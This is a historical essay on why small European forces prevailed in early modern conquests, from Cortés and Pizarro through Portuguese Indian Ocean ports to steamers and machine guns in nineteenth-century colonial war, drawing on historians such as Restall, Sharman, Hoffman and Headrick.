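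At Cajamarca, Pizarro hid his men in the buildings around the square and invited Atahualpa to visit. More than 30,000 Inca soldiers were camped nearby. Atahualpa arrived on a litter with his attendants. When a friar offered him a religious book, he threw it down, and the Spaniards attacked. Xerez claims that some attendants had slings and stones under their clothes, but he also says that none of them raised a weapon. About 2,000 Incas died in half an hour. On the Spanish side, Pizarro cut his hand and one horse was slightly wounded. Because this was a surprise attack on a crowd that did not resist, the losses show little about how the two armies would have fared in battle.

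Pizarro held Atahualpa for eight months, collected a huge ransom in gold and silver, and executed him in July 1533. By then Pizarro's partner, Diego de Almagro, had nearly doubled the Spanish force. The Spaniards marched to Cusco, the capital, and installed Atahualpa's half-brother Manco as a puppet ruler. At first Manco had reason to cooperate, because Atahualpa's generals had been killing his relatives. But the Spaniards imprisoned him, demanded more gold and took his wife.

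In the spring of 1536 Manco slipped away and raised an army that Spanish witnesses put at 100,000 or more. It besieged about 190 Spaniards and their native allies in Cusco for ten months. Another Inca army attacked Lima, Pizarro's new capital on the coast, and failed. The siege of Cusco ended in the spring of 1537, when Manco's army had shrunk and Almagro was returning from an expedition to Chile.

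| Date | Place | Spaniards | Native allies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 1519 | Tlaxcala | About 250 at the end | Fewer than 100 warriors | Near defeat, then an alliance |
| June–July 1520 | Flight from Tenochtitlan | More than 1,000 | Several thousand | Aztec victory |
| May–August 1521 | Siege of Tenochtitlan | More than 900 | Tens of thousands | Spanish and allied victory |
| November 1532 | Cajamarca | 168 | None in Xerez's account of the attack | Capture of Atahualpa |
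| May 1536–March 1537 | Siege of Cusco | About 190 | Number uncertain | Spaniards held the city |
| January 1537 | Ollantaytambo | About 100 | Perhaps 30,000 | Inca victory |

### Steel, horses and guns

The historian Matthew Restall thinks the steel sword was more useful than a horse, a gun and a war dog combined. In a passage of *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* reprinted in Far Outliers' *Germs and Steel, Not Guns, Aided Early Conquistadors* (2012), he points out that steel swords were longer and less brittle than Mexican blades of obsidian, a volcanic glass, and longer and sharper than Andean clubs and axes. A Spaniard with one could fight for hours, kill many opponents and come away with light wounds.

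Guns were much less useful, in Restall's view. Cannon were hard to move without roads, damp spoiled the powder, and a man with an early handgun was lucky to fire once before hand-to-hand fighting began. In Peru only three of the 177 men on the march in September 1532 had guns. Guns mattered more at Tenochtitlan, where Cortés had 18 cannon and could move some of them by water.

In *Heroics of social climbing cowboys* (Times Higher Education, 2004), a review of Restall's book, Samuel Edgerton objects that Restall underrates the mounted lancer, against whom the native armies had no effective defence. The fighting at Tlaxcala supports Edgerton, since horsemen broke the most dangerous attack. The two disagree less than this suggests, because Restall quotes the military historian John Guilmartin, who argued that the other Spanish advantages depended on good "hand-held slashing and piercing weapons",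 which include the horseman's lance.

The Spaniards had a nearly overwhelming advantage in hand-to-hand fighting on open ground, but they could not easily replace their dead. In the first ambush at Tlaxcala, the Tlaxcalans lost seventeen men for each Spaniard killed. At that ratio, the 250 Spaniards left at the end of the campaign would all have died after killing 4,250 opponents, fewer than half the number who made the night attack. One skirmish is a weak basis for this calculation, but it shows why a large advantage in each encounter was not enough to win a war of attrition.

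### The brigantines

The Aztecs had no ships like Cortés's brigantines. In 1520 Aztecs in canoes had attacked the fleeing Spaniards from both sides of the causeway. In the first battle on the lake in 1521, by Cortés's account, thirteen brigantines sailed downwind into more than 500 canoes, broke many of them and chased the rest back to the city. He called the ships "the key of the whole war". They protected the columns on the causeways and helped cut off the city's food.

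Spanish designs and fittings made the ships possible, but Cortés could not have built or launched them without allies. Tlaxcalans cut the timber and carried the ships in pieces to Texcoco. Cortés wrote that more than 8,000 local people worked there each day for fifty days, digging a canal to the lake about twelve feet deep and twelve feet wide. That is some 400,000 days of labour, which would have taken 900 Spaniards well over a year.

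### Allies

The archaeologist David Carballo argues in *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021) that the conquest of Mexico would have been impossible without native allies. Tlaxcala alone offered tens of thousands of experienced warriors, food, knowledge of the country and a refuge without which the survivors of 1520 would probably have died.

Spanish weapons mattered even with Tlaxcala's help. The Tlaxcalans had fought the Aztecs for decades, and Hassig describes their position in 1519 as ultimately hopeless. Armies in central Mexico tried to break through the enemy's line and attack it from the side, which was very hard when both sides had the same weapons. Spanish horsemen, guns and crossbows could open a gap, and a large allied army could then attack through it. A few hundred Spaniards were therefore far more effective beside 40,000 Tlaxcalans than alone.

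Spain's native allies had their own aims. In return for renewing the alliance in 1520, Tlaxcala demanded lordship over three neighbouring cities. Carballo explains that a victorious city in the region normally took tribute and left the losers to govern themselves, so the allies did not expect the direct rule that Spain later imposed. Hassig likewise argues that native peoples had no common cause in 1519, and that Tlaxcala, Texcoco, Tenochtitlan and others had separate interests.

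Success also brought Cortés more allies. According to his account in Fitch's *Cortes Wins New Indian Allies* (2004), Xochimilco and the mountain towns of the Otomi offered to join him during the siege and apologised for their delay. He also used force to keep allies. Just before the siege he hanged Xicotencatl, supposedly for desertion. Hassig doubts the charge and thinks Cortés wanted to remove a rival of his friends in Tlaxcala.

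In Peru, allies mattered less at Cajamarca than afterwards. The Cañari and Chachapoya, whom the Incas had conquered only two or three generations earlier, fought for Spain, as did the Huanca of the central highlands. They supplied porters, food and most of the foot soldiers for the later campaigns.

### Smallpox and civil war

Smallpox reached Mexico with Narváez's expedition and was raging in Tenochtitlan by the autumn of 1520. Moctezuma's successor, Cuitlahuac, died of it within months of taking power. Most Spaniards were probably immune because they had caught the disease as children.

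Historians disagree about how deadly this first epidemic was. Francis Brooks called it "a mild attack of smallpox" with little lasting effect. McCaa (1994), in *Spanish and Nahuatl Views on Smallpox and Demographic Catastrophe*, reexamined the sources in Spanish and Nahuatl, the Aztec language, and concluded that it was a catastrophe.

Even a severe epidemic explains only part of the outcome. Cortés had survived the fighting with Tlaxcala and entered Tenochtitlan before the epidemic began, and it struck his allies too. It killed Maxixcatl, his main supporter among the rulers of Tlaxcala, who left a boy of twelve or thirteen as his heir. The disease probably did more to weaken Tenochtitlan before the siege than to change the balance of forces in the field.

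In Peru, civil war helped the Spaniards more clearly than disease did. The emperor Huayna Capac had died in the 1520s, and his sons Huascar and Atahualpa fought over the succession. Many historians think he died of smallpox that had spread south ahead of the Spaniards, but the evidence is later and less certain than for Mexico. Xerez did hear that a "great pestilence", along with war, had emptied the coastal town of Tumbez.

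Atahualpa had just won the civil war against Huascar when Pizarro arrived. According to Xerez, he had sent 40,000 men to take Cusco, and 10,000 of them remained there as a garrison, far from Cajamarca. He had also made enemies. One chief told the Spaniards that Atahualpa had killed 4,000 of the 5,000 people in the chief's territory. In Cusco, Huascar's former supporters could at first see the Spaniards as useful against Atahualpa's generals.

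### Hostages and experience

The Spanish had made a habit of taking rulers hostage well before Cajamarca. Xerez records that on the way there Pizarro seized the chief of one coastal town, and on the island of Puná the chief and his three sons. Cortés had lived in the Caribbean for about fifteen years before he sailed for Mexico, and Pizarro had spent more than twenty in the Americas. Pizarro also knew what Cortés had done, but there is no sign that Atahualpa had heard of Moctezuma.

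This difference in knowledge helps to explain why Atahualpa entered the square. He later said that his captains had told him not to take the Spaniards seriously. Their advice was reasonable given how few Spaniards there were, but they overlooked what a surprise attack on the ruler himself could do.

A captive ruler was useful to the Spanish only while his subjects obeyed him. Atahualpa's generals held back while he was alive, and from captivity he had Huascar killed, which removed the other claimant to the throne. In Tenochtitlan, the Aztecs stopped obeying Moctezuma and chose Cuitlahuac in his place. A puppet ruler could also turn against the Spanish, as Manco did, because his real claim to the throne allowed him to raise an army in his own name.

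### How their opponents adapted

The Aztecs soon learned to fight where horses could not go. They cut gaps in the causeways and often reopened them at night after the Spaniards had filled them during the day. Cortés wrote, in a passage from Fitch's *Cortes Explains Why Spaniards Cannot Stay in Tenochtitlan Overnight* (2004), that one morning two of the three canals across his road were again as difficult to cross as before, and that the fighting lasted from eight until one. The Aztecs also hid stakes under the water to trap the brigantines and fixed captured swords to long poles to use against horses. On 30 June 1521 they captured a small cannon, crossbows and muskets, but they had no supply of powder and no time to train.

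Manco's commanders did better in the mountains. In 1536 they let Spanish relief columns enter narrow valleys, blocked the exits and rolled boulders down on the soldiers. They destroyed several columns and killed roughly 200 men, more than Pizarro had brought to Cajamarca. At Cusco, Inca slingers set the thatched roofs on fire with red-hot stones, and others dug pits and threw weighted cords to bring down horses. When Hernando Pizarro, Francisco's brother, attacked Manco's base at Ollantaytambo in January 1537, the defenders flooded the plain to stop his cavalry. Manco rode a captured horse, and some of his men used Spanish weapons.

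These methods offset much of the Spanish advantage on broken ground but little of it on flat ground. At Lima, Spanish cavalry charged the Inca army on the coastal plain and killed its general. Manco also could not keep a large army of farmers mobilized indefinitely, while ships brought the Spanish more men and horses from Panama, Mexico and the Caribbean.

### How long control took

Manco withdrew to Vilcabamba, in the forested mountains north-west of Cusco, where he and his sons ruled an independent state. In a World History Encyclopedia interview about his book *The Last Days of the Incas*, Kim MacQuarrie describes a 36-year guerrilla war. Spanish troops captured the last ruler, Túpac Amaru, in 1572, forty years after Cajamarca. The conquerors also fought one another for much of the first half of that period. The Pizarros had Almagro executed in 1538, and his supporters murdered Francisco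 Pizarro in 1541.

Spain gained control of central Mexico faster because it took over a working tribute system. Even there, Tlaxcala bargained for partial self-government through the rest of the century, and the Mixtón War, a large revolt in the west, lasted from 1540 to 1542. The last independent Maya kingdom, farther south, did not fall until 1697.

### Where the same methods failed

More Spanish expeditions failed than succeeded, according to Restall. His examples of failure are the early attempts on Yucatán, campaigns in the mountains of Oaxaca and Gonzalo Pizarro's journey into the Amazon. He attributes the successes to a combination of disease, native disunity and steel, and thinks expeditions like those of Cortés and Francisco Pizarro would very likely have failed without any one of the three. But the failed expeditions had steel too, so steel cannot explain why some expeditions succeeded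 and others did not.

Florida is the best comparison. Narváez, the man Cortés had beaten, landed there in 1528 with about 400 men. His force ran out of food, lost touch with its ships and tried to escape on home-made boats. Only four of those who had marched inland are known to have reached Mexico, eight years later. Hernando de Soto, who had been one of Pizarro's captains at Cajamarca, came in 1539 with more than 600 men and over 200 horses, a much stronger force than Pizarro's. Like Pizarro, he seized chiefs as he went. His men won battles, though at heavy cost, but found no empire whose ruler could hand over a whole country. De Soto died in 1542, and about half his men survived.

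Spain also struggled against peoples who had no capital to capture. From about 1550 the Chichimeca, mobile groups of archers in the dry country north of the old Aztec lands, raided the roads to the silver mines. After some forty years of war, Spanish officials largely bought peace with food, cloth and tools, and settled Tlaxcalan families in the area.

The Mapuche of southern Chile had time to learn how the Spanish fought. One of their leaders, Lautaro, had worked as a groom for the Spanish governor, Pedro de Valdivia, and knew how horses tired. In 1553 he attacked in successive waves, and his men destroyed Valdivia's force and killed Valdivia. The Mapuche then bred captured horses and became skilled cavalry. In 1598 they killed another governor, Martín García Óñez de Loyola, who had captured Túpac Amaru 26 years earlier. Within a few years Spain had lost its towns on the mainland south of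 the Biobío River, and most Mapuche land stayed independent until Chile conquered it in the 1880s.

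## How did Portugal take Indian Ocean ports from larger powers?

Portugal's technological lead in Asia was at sea, and the Portuguese used it to take ports rather than countries. Vasco da Gama reached India in 1498. By 1515 the Portuguese held Goa on India's west coast, Malacca on the main sea route to China, and Hormuz at the mouth of the Persian Gulf. They took each with fewer than 2,500 men. Unlike the Spaniards in Mexico and Peru, they did not overthrow an empire, and several of their attacks on defended cities failed.

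The Portuguese mainly wanted to control the spice trade. In 1501 King Manuel declared himself lord of the "conquest, navigation, and commerce" of Ethiopia, Arabia, Persia and India, but the claim had little effect on most rulers there.

### Guns, hulls and forts

In *Gunboat Diplomacy*, the political scientist J. C. Sharman attributes the European advantage at sea to guns that could sink ships, sturdier hulls and better rigging. Asian ships had long carried guns, Chinese ones probably since the 1300s, but these were small weapons for killing crews. The Portuguese also had cannon heavy enough to make a hole in a ship at the waterline.

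This suited the Portuguese well against fleets that relied on numbers. Indian captains usually tried to surround an enemy ship and board it. De la Garza's *Command of the Coast*, a study of the Mughal navy, finds that in the major battles up to 1509, large, heavily armed European ships kept the smaller vessels from closing in. Boats that did get alongside were much lower than a carrack, the largest type of Portuguese ship, so their crews had to climb its sides under fire.

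Galleys also had to point at their target to fire their heavy guns, which had to go in the bow because oars took up most of the space along the sides. A sailing ship could fire from its sides. A shot that struck the rowing benches could also leave a galley unable to manoeuvre.

Heavy guns needed a strong hull. European shipbuilders fastened planks to a rigid frame, while most Indian builders joined the planks first, with stitching or wooden pegs. De la Garza explains that the Indian hulls were too flexible to bear the weight and recoil of many large guns. Asian rulers therefore could not simply put Portuguese-style cannon on the ships they already had. Portuguese hulls, designed for the rough North Atlantic, could also withstand most fire from small guns. Indian ships were still well made, since Indian teak could last more than four times as long as European oak or pine, and Europeans later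 had ships built in Indian yards.

Better rigging let European ships sail closer to the wind, so their captains could often choose when to fight and when to leave. In a calm, a river or a crowded harbour, they lost that choice, and oared boats could reach them. Sharman notes that Europeans lost fairly regularly close to shore until steam engines arrived in the nineteenth century.

Forts allowed the Portuguese to stay. A squadron needed somewhere to repair its ships, store powder and wait out the monsoon, the season of storms that closed much of India's west coast to shipping. A stone fort at the water's edge provided such a place, and its guns covered the anchorage. An army could surround the fort on land but could not easily starve it out as long as Portuguese ships could bring in food and men.

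### Diu, 1509

The Portuguese threatened the income of everyone who profited from the older spice route through the Red Sea and Egypt. The Mamluk sultanate, which ruled Egypt, sent a fleet to India to join forces with Gujarat, a wealthy sultanate in the north-west. In March 1508 the allies trapped a Portuguese squadron in the harbour at Chaul, south of modern Mumbai. They killed its commander, Lourenço de Almeida, after his ship caught on fishing stakes.

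On 3 February 1509 his father, the Portuguese viceroy Francisco de Almeida, attacked the allied fleet at Diu, a port in Gujarat, with 18 ships. The coalition, which now included boats from the trading city of Calicut in south-west India, had ten carracks, 36 galleys and at least 70 smaller boats. Almeida's men sank or captured every Mamluk ship. By the usual figures, 32 men died on the Portuguese side and about 1,700 on the other.

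Guns were only part of the reason the Portuguese won at Diu. The allied fleet stayed at anchor in the harbour, hoping for help from the shore batteries, and so gave up the mobility of its galleys. This let the Portuguese come alongside the Mamluk carracks and board them. Cannon fire kept most of the light boats away while armoured infantry fought on deck.

The coalition's members also had different aims. Malik Ayyaz, who governed Diu for the sultan of Gujarat, had little wish to see either the Mamluks or the Portuguese control his port. He did not commit fully to the battle and made peace immediately afterwards. Almeida left without taking the city because he thought Portugal had too few men to garrison it.

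### Albuquerque's ports

Afonso de Albuquerque, who succeeded Almeida as governor later in 1509, thought a fleet without fortified bases could not last. His first conquest was Goa, which belonged to the sultanate of Bijapur. Timoji, a Hindu privateer, suggested the target and supplied 2,000 men. He and Albuquerque took the city early in 1510 with little fighting, while its ruler was away.

Bijapur sent an army of over 40,000 in response and drove the Portuguese out within months. The monsoon then kept Albuquerque's ships in the river until August, short of food and under fire. He returned in November, after Bijapur's main army had left, and stormed the city in a day. His men then massacred much of the Muslim population. This is one reason the usual figure of 6,800 dead on the other side is not a good measure of the fighting.

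At Malacca in the summer of 1511, Albuquerque faced a sultan with some 20,000 men, war elephants and many guns. The town lay on both sides of a river, and its defence depended on the bridge. The Portuguese took the bridge in their first assault but could not hold it overnight. In the second, they floated a tall junk, a type of Chinese cargo ship, up to the bridge on the tide and fired down from it. Chinese merchants who had quarrelled with the sultan lent them vessels. The sultan withdrew inland, apparently expecting the Portuguese to loot the town and leave, but they built a fort.

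Portugal took Hormuz mostly through intimidation. Albuquerque had forced its king to pay tribute in 1507, but several of his captains deserted him before he could finish a fort. In 1515 he returned with 27 ships, 1,500 Portuguese and 700 men from Malabar. He had the king's overbearing chief minister killed at a meeting, took over the fort and left the king on the throne. Persia also claimed Hormuz but had no navy to send.

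The table below lists these battles alongside later ones with comparable figures. Most of the numbers go back to Portuguese chroniclers, who had reason to exaggerate the size of enemy armies.

| Date | Place | Portuguese side | Opposing side | Portuguese losses | Result for Portugal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 1508 | Chaul | 8 ships | 12 Mamluk ships, 40 Gujarati galleys | About 140 men | Defeat |
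| February 1509 | Diu | 18 ships; 800 Portuguese, 400 Malabar soldiers | 10 carracks, 36 galleys, at least 70 boats; about 5,000 men | 32 dead | Victory |
| November 1510 | Goa | 34 ships; 1,680 Portuguese | 8,000–10,000 men | 50 dead | City captured |
| August 1511 | Malacca | 16 ships; 1,500 Portuguese, 800 Chinese and Indian auxiliaries | 20,000 men | 28 dead | City captured |
| February 1531 | Diu | About 400 vessels; 30,000 men, mostly not Portuguese | 10,000–12,000 men | At least 31 dead | Attack failed |
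| June–November 1538 | Diu | 600 men in the fort | 22,000 men | All but 40 dead or wounded | Fort held |
| 1570–1571 | Goa | 650 soldiers and 3,000 militia at first | About 100,000 men | Unknown | City held |

### Where Portuguese attacks failed

In January 1510, between the battle of Diu and the first attack on Goa, Albuquerque and a newly arrived nobleman, Fernando Coutinho, landed at Calicut to destroy the city. They burned part of it, and Coutinho led his men inland to loot the ruler's palace. The defenders caught them on the way back in narrow lanes, where the ships' guns could not help. Coutinho and dozens of others died, and Albuquerque was badly wounded. Portuguese fleets had beaten Calicut's at sea for years, most heavily in 1503, but their naval superiority gave little help to troops a mile or so from the shore.

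Aden, at the entrance to the Red Sea, had high walls and a prepared garrison. Albuquerque attacked it in March 1513 with more than a thousand Portuguese and several hundred Malabar soldiers. So many men crowded onto the scaling ladders that the ladders broke, stranding the first men over the wall. Albuquerque gave up the same day. Without a base at Aden, Portugal could not close the Red Sea, and Muslim merchants went on carrying spices to Egypt.

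The Portuguese also lost to the Chinese navy. The Ming dynasty resented Portugal's conquest of Malacca, whose sultan had been a Chinese tributary, and the behaviour of Portuguese traders near Canton. In 1521 a Chinese fleet of about fifty ships blockaded a handful of Portuguese vessels at Tunmen, near modern Hong Kong. Three of the Portuguese vessels escaped under cover of a storm. The next year another Portuguese squadron tried to reopen trade, and the Chinese captured or destroyed two of its ships.

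Both Chinese victories owed much to superior numbers, but also to the spread of Portuguese gunmaking. Chinese accounts say that Wang Hong, the commander at Tunmen, learned how to make Portuguese guns from Chinese craftsmen who had worked on the foreigners' ships. Within a few years Ming workshops were making the same type of small breech-loading cannon, which was much easier to copy than the ships. The Portuguese settled at Macau in 1557 with the permission of Chinese officials, and later paid an annual rent to stay there.

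Diu resisted a much larger Portuguese attack in 1531, when an Ottoman gunnery expert, Mustafa Bayram, directed the defence. Portugal got its fort there four years later by negotiation. The sultan of Gujarat was losing a war against the Mughals, who had begun conquering northern India in 1526, and he granted the site in exchange for help.

### Control of the sea, and its limits

Portugal's lead gave it limited dominance. It held a chain of ports from East Africa to Malacca and tried to tax the trade between them. Ships in the Indian Ocean had to buy a Portuguese pass and pay duties at Portuguese ports. Those caught without a pass risked capture or sinking. Sharman agrees with historians who call this a protection racket, since the pass mainly protected merchants from the Portuguese themselves.

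The scheme made money, at least at first. In 1518 the king earned more from spices than from all of Portugal's home territory. But the passes were only partly effective, because Portugal had too few ships to police so large an ocean, and Sharman suggests that high official prices encouraged smuggling and corruption. Portugal might have earned more from peaceful trade.

On land, Portuguese power usually ended not far beyond the walls. A ruler in Sri Lanka proposed that the Christians be lords of the sea while he remained lord of the land, and one sixteenth-century South Asian writer described the Portuguese as brave on ships but less so ashore.

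Sharman argues that the great land empires tolerated the Portuguese because their rulers had little interest in the open sea. These empires could mount large operations overseas. Between 1405 and 1433 Ming China sent armed fleets with up to 26,000 men as far as East Africa, and the Ottoman expedition to Diu in 1538 was the largest in the Indian Ocean that century. But their rulers lived mainly on taxes from land and faced their most dangerous enemies there. A ruler of Gujarat called wars at sea "merchants' affairs", beneath the dignity of kings. The Mughals found it cheaper to pay Europeans off than to build an ocean-going navy against them, and the Ottomans, after intermittent fighting, proposed that each side let the other trade.

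De la Garza describes a substantial Mughal navy, which Emperor Akbar organised after he conquered Gujarat and Bengal in the 1570s. Sharman quotes historians who thought seafaring completely foreign to the Mughal elite, but that is too strong a claim about coastal waters. The navy had one fleet on each side of India, twelve pay grades for sailors, and European gunners and shipwrights. In 1665 it sent 288 ships and more than 20,000 men along the Bengal coast to take the port of Chittagong. Its galleys and river boats worked closely with the army. De la Garza calls this "command of the coast", in contrast to the command of the ocean that European states wanted.

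Both accounts fit the idea that Portugal and these empires wanted largely different things. The Portuguese paid for the silk, spices and cotton they bought, often with silver that Indian and Chinese rulers welcomed, and a fort at the edge of an empire did not threaten its harvest taxes. Some states did fight the Portuguese. Bijapur besieged Goa for most of 1571 as part of a wider alliance to expel them. The defenders held out because supplies and reinforcements kept arriving by sea.

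A few states adopted the Portuguese approach of combining trade with naval force. Aceh, in northern Sumatra, built up its navy in the second half of the sixteenth century and shipped its own spices past the Portuguese to the Red Sea. Oman used the approach with great success from the mid-seventeenth century. But Portugal lost most heavily to other Europeans. A Persian army took Hormuz in 1622 with the help of English ships, and the Dutch took Malacca in 1641. Goa and Diu stayed Portuguese until India seized them in 1961.

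### Did Europeans have a military lead before 1800?

Historians have drawn very different conclusions from these events. Geoffrey Parker, in *The Military Revolution* (1988), argued that changes in European warfare between about 1500 and 1800 prepared the way for Western dominance. Engineers responded to siege cannon by building bastioned fortresses, which had low, thick walls and angled platforms from which guns could cover the whole perimeter. Armies learned to fire muskets in volleys, one rank shooting while the others reloaded. Navies put rows of heavy guns along the sides of their ships. Kinkel (2019), in a review of Sharman's *Empires of the Weak*, summarises the theory as saying that guns and fortresses required larger and better-trained armies, which in turn required bigger bureaucracies.

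Only part of Parker's argument can explain Albuquerque's victories. European armies did not adopt systematic volley fire until the 1590s, and the Portuguese built most of their bastioned forts in Asia after Albuquerque's death. The naval part fits much better. Parker later modified his argument with Sanjay Subrahmanyam, a historian of the Portuguese empire. In *Arms and the Asian*, Subrahmanyam and Parker (2008) argue that new military techniques reached Asia by two separate routes, one of them through Muslim powers. The Ottoman gunner at Diu in 1531 is an example. If European-style gunnery could arrive from Istanbul as well as Lisbon, Portugal's lead in guns was bound to be short.

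In *Why Was It Europeans Who Conquered the World?*, the economic historian Philip Hoffman asks why Europeans developed gunpowder weapons further than the Chinese, who had invented them, or the Asian and Middle Eastern armies that used them expertly. He argues that western European rulers competed in an unusual way, in a tournament where they spent heavily for a prize that only the winner received. Rulers elsewhere also fought constantly, so in his view competition alone cannot explain the difference.

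In the simplest version, two rulers can fight over a prize worth *P*. Each who enters pays a fixed cost *b* to set up an army and navy, then chooses a level of military effort, *z*. A ruler's chance of winning is his share of the total effort. Each unit of effort costs him *c*, which is high if his subjects resist taxes or his officials are inefficient. Ruler 1's expected gain is:

*P* × *z*₁ / (*z*₁ + *z*₂) − *c*₁*z*₁ − *b*

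The first term is the prize multiplied by his chance of winning it, and the other two are his costs. If each ruler chooses his best effort given the other's, and ruler 2 is the one with the higher cost per unit, both will fight only if:

*P* ≥ *b* × (1 + *c*₂/*c*₁)²

So war requires a valuable prize, a low cost of entry and rivals who can raise resources at about the same cost. Suppose the prize is worth 100, entry costs 10, and each unit of effort costs both rulers 1. The right-hand side is 40, which is less than 100, so they fight. Each puts in 25 units and has an even chance of winning, for an expected gain of 50 − 25 − 10 = 15.

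If effort costs ruler 2 three times as much, the right-hand side rises to 160. If he fought, his best choice would be 6.25 units of effort against his rival's 18.75. He would have a one-in-four chance of winning and an expected payoff of 25 − 18.75 − 10 = −3.75. He therefore stays out, and ruler 1 takes the prize without a fight.

Hoffman turns this into a theory of technology by assuming that armies learn from fighting. The more effort rulers put into war, the more chances they have to find a better gun, ship or drill. The rulers put in a total of 50 units of effort in the first case and none in the second. Hoffman thinks western Europe resembled the first case, with kings of roughly similar strength who fought often and could tax heavily. China was closer to the second because it had no equal nearby. It also fought mostly nomadic horsemen, against whom early guns were of limited use. India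 had plenty of wars, but in Hoffman's account its rulers found it harder to raise revenue for them.

The tournament argument explains the long run well. Hoffman dates European dominance of gunpowder weapons to the eighteenth century, which is about when gradual learning would have produced a gap. The argument explains less about 1510, when the tournament had not been running for long, and it does not explain why an advantage in European siege warfare should have helped a few hundred men in a Malabar town.

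Tonio Andrade, a historian of China, thinks Europe's lead over China in land warfare opened late and was not continuous. In *The Gunpowder Age* (2016) he argues that China fell behind from about 1450, when it fought few major wars, and caught up after it encountered Portuguese guns. For roughly the next century and a half, Chinese and European armies were about equal. Chinese soldiers also used volley fire, and in 1662 a Chinese army took Taiwan from the Dutch. China fell behind again during a long peace after the middle of the eighteenth century. Andrade makes two exceptions to this parity, since Europeans were ahead in broadside-firing warships and bastioned fortresses. The Portuguese held their ports with ships and forts, so his account is compatible with an early Portuguese lead in what they needed.

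Sharman accepts the naval advantage but denies that Europeans were generally superior on land to Asian or African opponents before the late 1700s. In *Myths of military revolution* he points out that European expeditions overseas lacked the large drilled armies of Parker's theory. He credits expansion before the Industrial Revolution to local allies and, above all, to deference towards powerful Asian and African states. Albuquerque's campaigns support the point about allies well, and Portugal's rent for Macau is a clear example of deference.

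Sharman's claim that Europeans won the Asian seas largely "by default" is harder to accept for the first decades. The Mamluks and Gujarat sent a fleet to stop the Portuguese and lost it in a day. The Ottomans also tried, and 600 men in a fort defeated them. *Power and Profit at Sea*, the published version of his argument, weighs the two causes more evenly. It holds that Europeans had both the technical capacity and the cultural inclination to control the seas, and that Eastern empires lacked both.

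A StrategyPage review, *Challenging the Idea of European Military Prowess in the Age of Expansion*, finds Sharman's argument convincing. It repeats his point that the Ottomans, the Mughals, the Chinese and others built large land empires in this period, while European states did so only in the Americas, where disease mattered more than military superiority. But Britain later conquered a large part of India's interior. One possible reason is climate rather than weapons. Roy (2025) argues in *Origins of Colonialism* that India's monsoon climate, with its extreme seasons and low crop yields, weakened empires that depended on taxing land. Dependence on land taxes had also led Indian rulers to leave the sea to the Portuguese two centuries earlier.

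## What did industrial weapons change in colonial war?

Portuguese guns had reached little farther than the shore. In the nineteenth century steamers carried heavy guns up rivers, and new rifles and machine guns let small forces stop much larger armies in the open. At Omdurman in 1898 about 200 Mahdist soldiers died for each man killed on the British and Egyptian side. That victory also depended on a railway, which took half the money for the war, and on African soldiers, who made up more than two-thirds of the winning army.

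### Headrick's tools of empire

The American historian Daniel Headrick gave the best-known account of these changes in a 1979 article and a book, *The Tools of Empire* (1981). Historians had long argued about why European states conquered so much of Africa and Asia in the late nineteenth century. According to *Imperialism and War Technology*, a summary of the article, some stressed political motives, others stressed economic ones, and some denied that technology made any difference. Headrick replied that a state also needs the means to conquer, and that new tools made conquest cheap enough to be tempting.

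New technologies removed different obstacles to colonial conquest. Flat-bottomed steamers carried guns and troops up shallow rivers. Quinine, a drug made from tree bark, protected Europeans against malaria. Breech-loading rifles and machine guns helped armies win battles. Railways, telegraph cables and the Suez Canal let governments supply and direct distant forces.

The tools also depended on one another. *Technology and Imperialism*, a teaching text that draws on Headrick, notes that steamers worked well in Africa in the 1830s but that malaria soon killed most of the British who went with them. In 1854 the crew of the steamer *Pleiad* took quinine daily on a voyage up the Niger, and none of the Europeans died.

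### From the musket to the Maxim

Early breech-loaders leaked gas and used fragile paper cartridges. Metal cartridges solved both problems, and in 1871 Britain adopted the Martini-Henry, a single-shot breech-loader that used them. The Lee-Metford of 1888 added a magazine, which held several cartridges ready to fire. Smokeless powder followed, so smoke no longer revealed riflemen's positions or blocked their view of the enemy after a few shots.

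Hiram Maxim's machine gun, invented in the 1880s, used the recoil of each shot to load the next. It kept firing as long as the gunner pressed the trigger, and a water jacket cooled the barrel. World History Encyclopedia's *Battle of Omdurman* reports that it jammed far less often than the older Gatling gun.

| Weapon | Rounds a minute | Useful range against a mass of men |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothbore musket | 2 to 3 | About 100 yards |
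| Martini-Henry | 12 | About 300 yards |
| Lee-Metford | About 20 | About 800 yards |
| Maxim gun | 500 to 600 | More than 1,000 yards |

The ranges for the two rifles come from Winston Churchill's account of Omdurman in *The River War*. He reports that the Mahdist attack stopped about 800 yards from the British, who had Lee-Metfords, but came within 300 yards of Sudanese soldiers with Martini-Henrys. The comparison overstates the difference between the rifles, because the British were also better trained to shoot. A post on the collectors' forum Ethnographic Arms & Armour describes the two rifles' maximum ranges as comparable.

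Longer range and faster fire multiply each other's effect. Churchill saw Mahdist infantry advance at nearly seven miles an hour, or about 200 yards a minute. At that pace, a man crosses the last 100 yards in half a minute, long enough for a defender with a musket to fire once or twice. A defender with a Martini-Henry who opens fire at 300 yards has time for 18 shots, and one with a Lee-Metford who starts at 800 yards has time for 80. Soldiers could not sustain these rates because their rifles became too hot to hold, but even a fraction of that fire would stop most charges.

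According to Weapons and Warfare, magazine rifles had less effect on African warfare than one might expect, because older breech-loaders could already stop a charge in the open. In the bush, where attackers sprang ambushes at close range, many observers thought the magazine rifles' smaller bullets did not stop a man quickly enough.

### The *Nemesis* in China

The First Opium War began when China tried to end the illegal opium trade. In March 1839 Lin Zexu, the imperial commissioner at Canton, demanded all the opium aboard ships in the river, according to pdavis.nl's *Anglo-Chinese War ("Opium war") of 1838*. Britain sent an expedition the next year.

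The *Nemesis*, an iron paddle steamer, joined the British fleet during the First Anglo-Chinese War. The shipbuilder John Laird had built her in secrecy in 1839, according to the Grace's Guide entry *Nemesis*. She carried only two 32-pounder guns and four small ones, while *W.L. Clowes on the First Anglo-Chinese War ("Opium war") of 1838* lists the sailing battleship *Blenheim* with 72. But the *Nemesis* needed only about six feet of water and could move without wind.

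On 7 January 1841 about fifteen Chinese war junks lay in shallow water near the mouth of the Pearl River. The British iron steamer Nemesis had a shallow enough draught to bring her 32-pounders into range, according to an early history quoted in Wattis Fine Art's *The Hon. E.I. Co. Iron Steamer Nemesis*. One of her rockets blew up a junk, and the squadron scattered. Two weeks later the British representative, Charles Elliot, agreed terms that gave Britain Hong Kong. Both governments rejected them, but Elliot did not learn of London's refusal for months because there was no telegraph to China.

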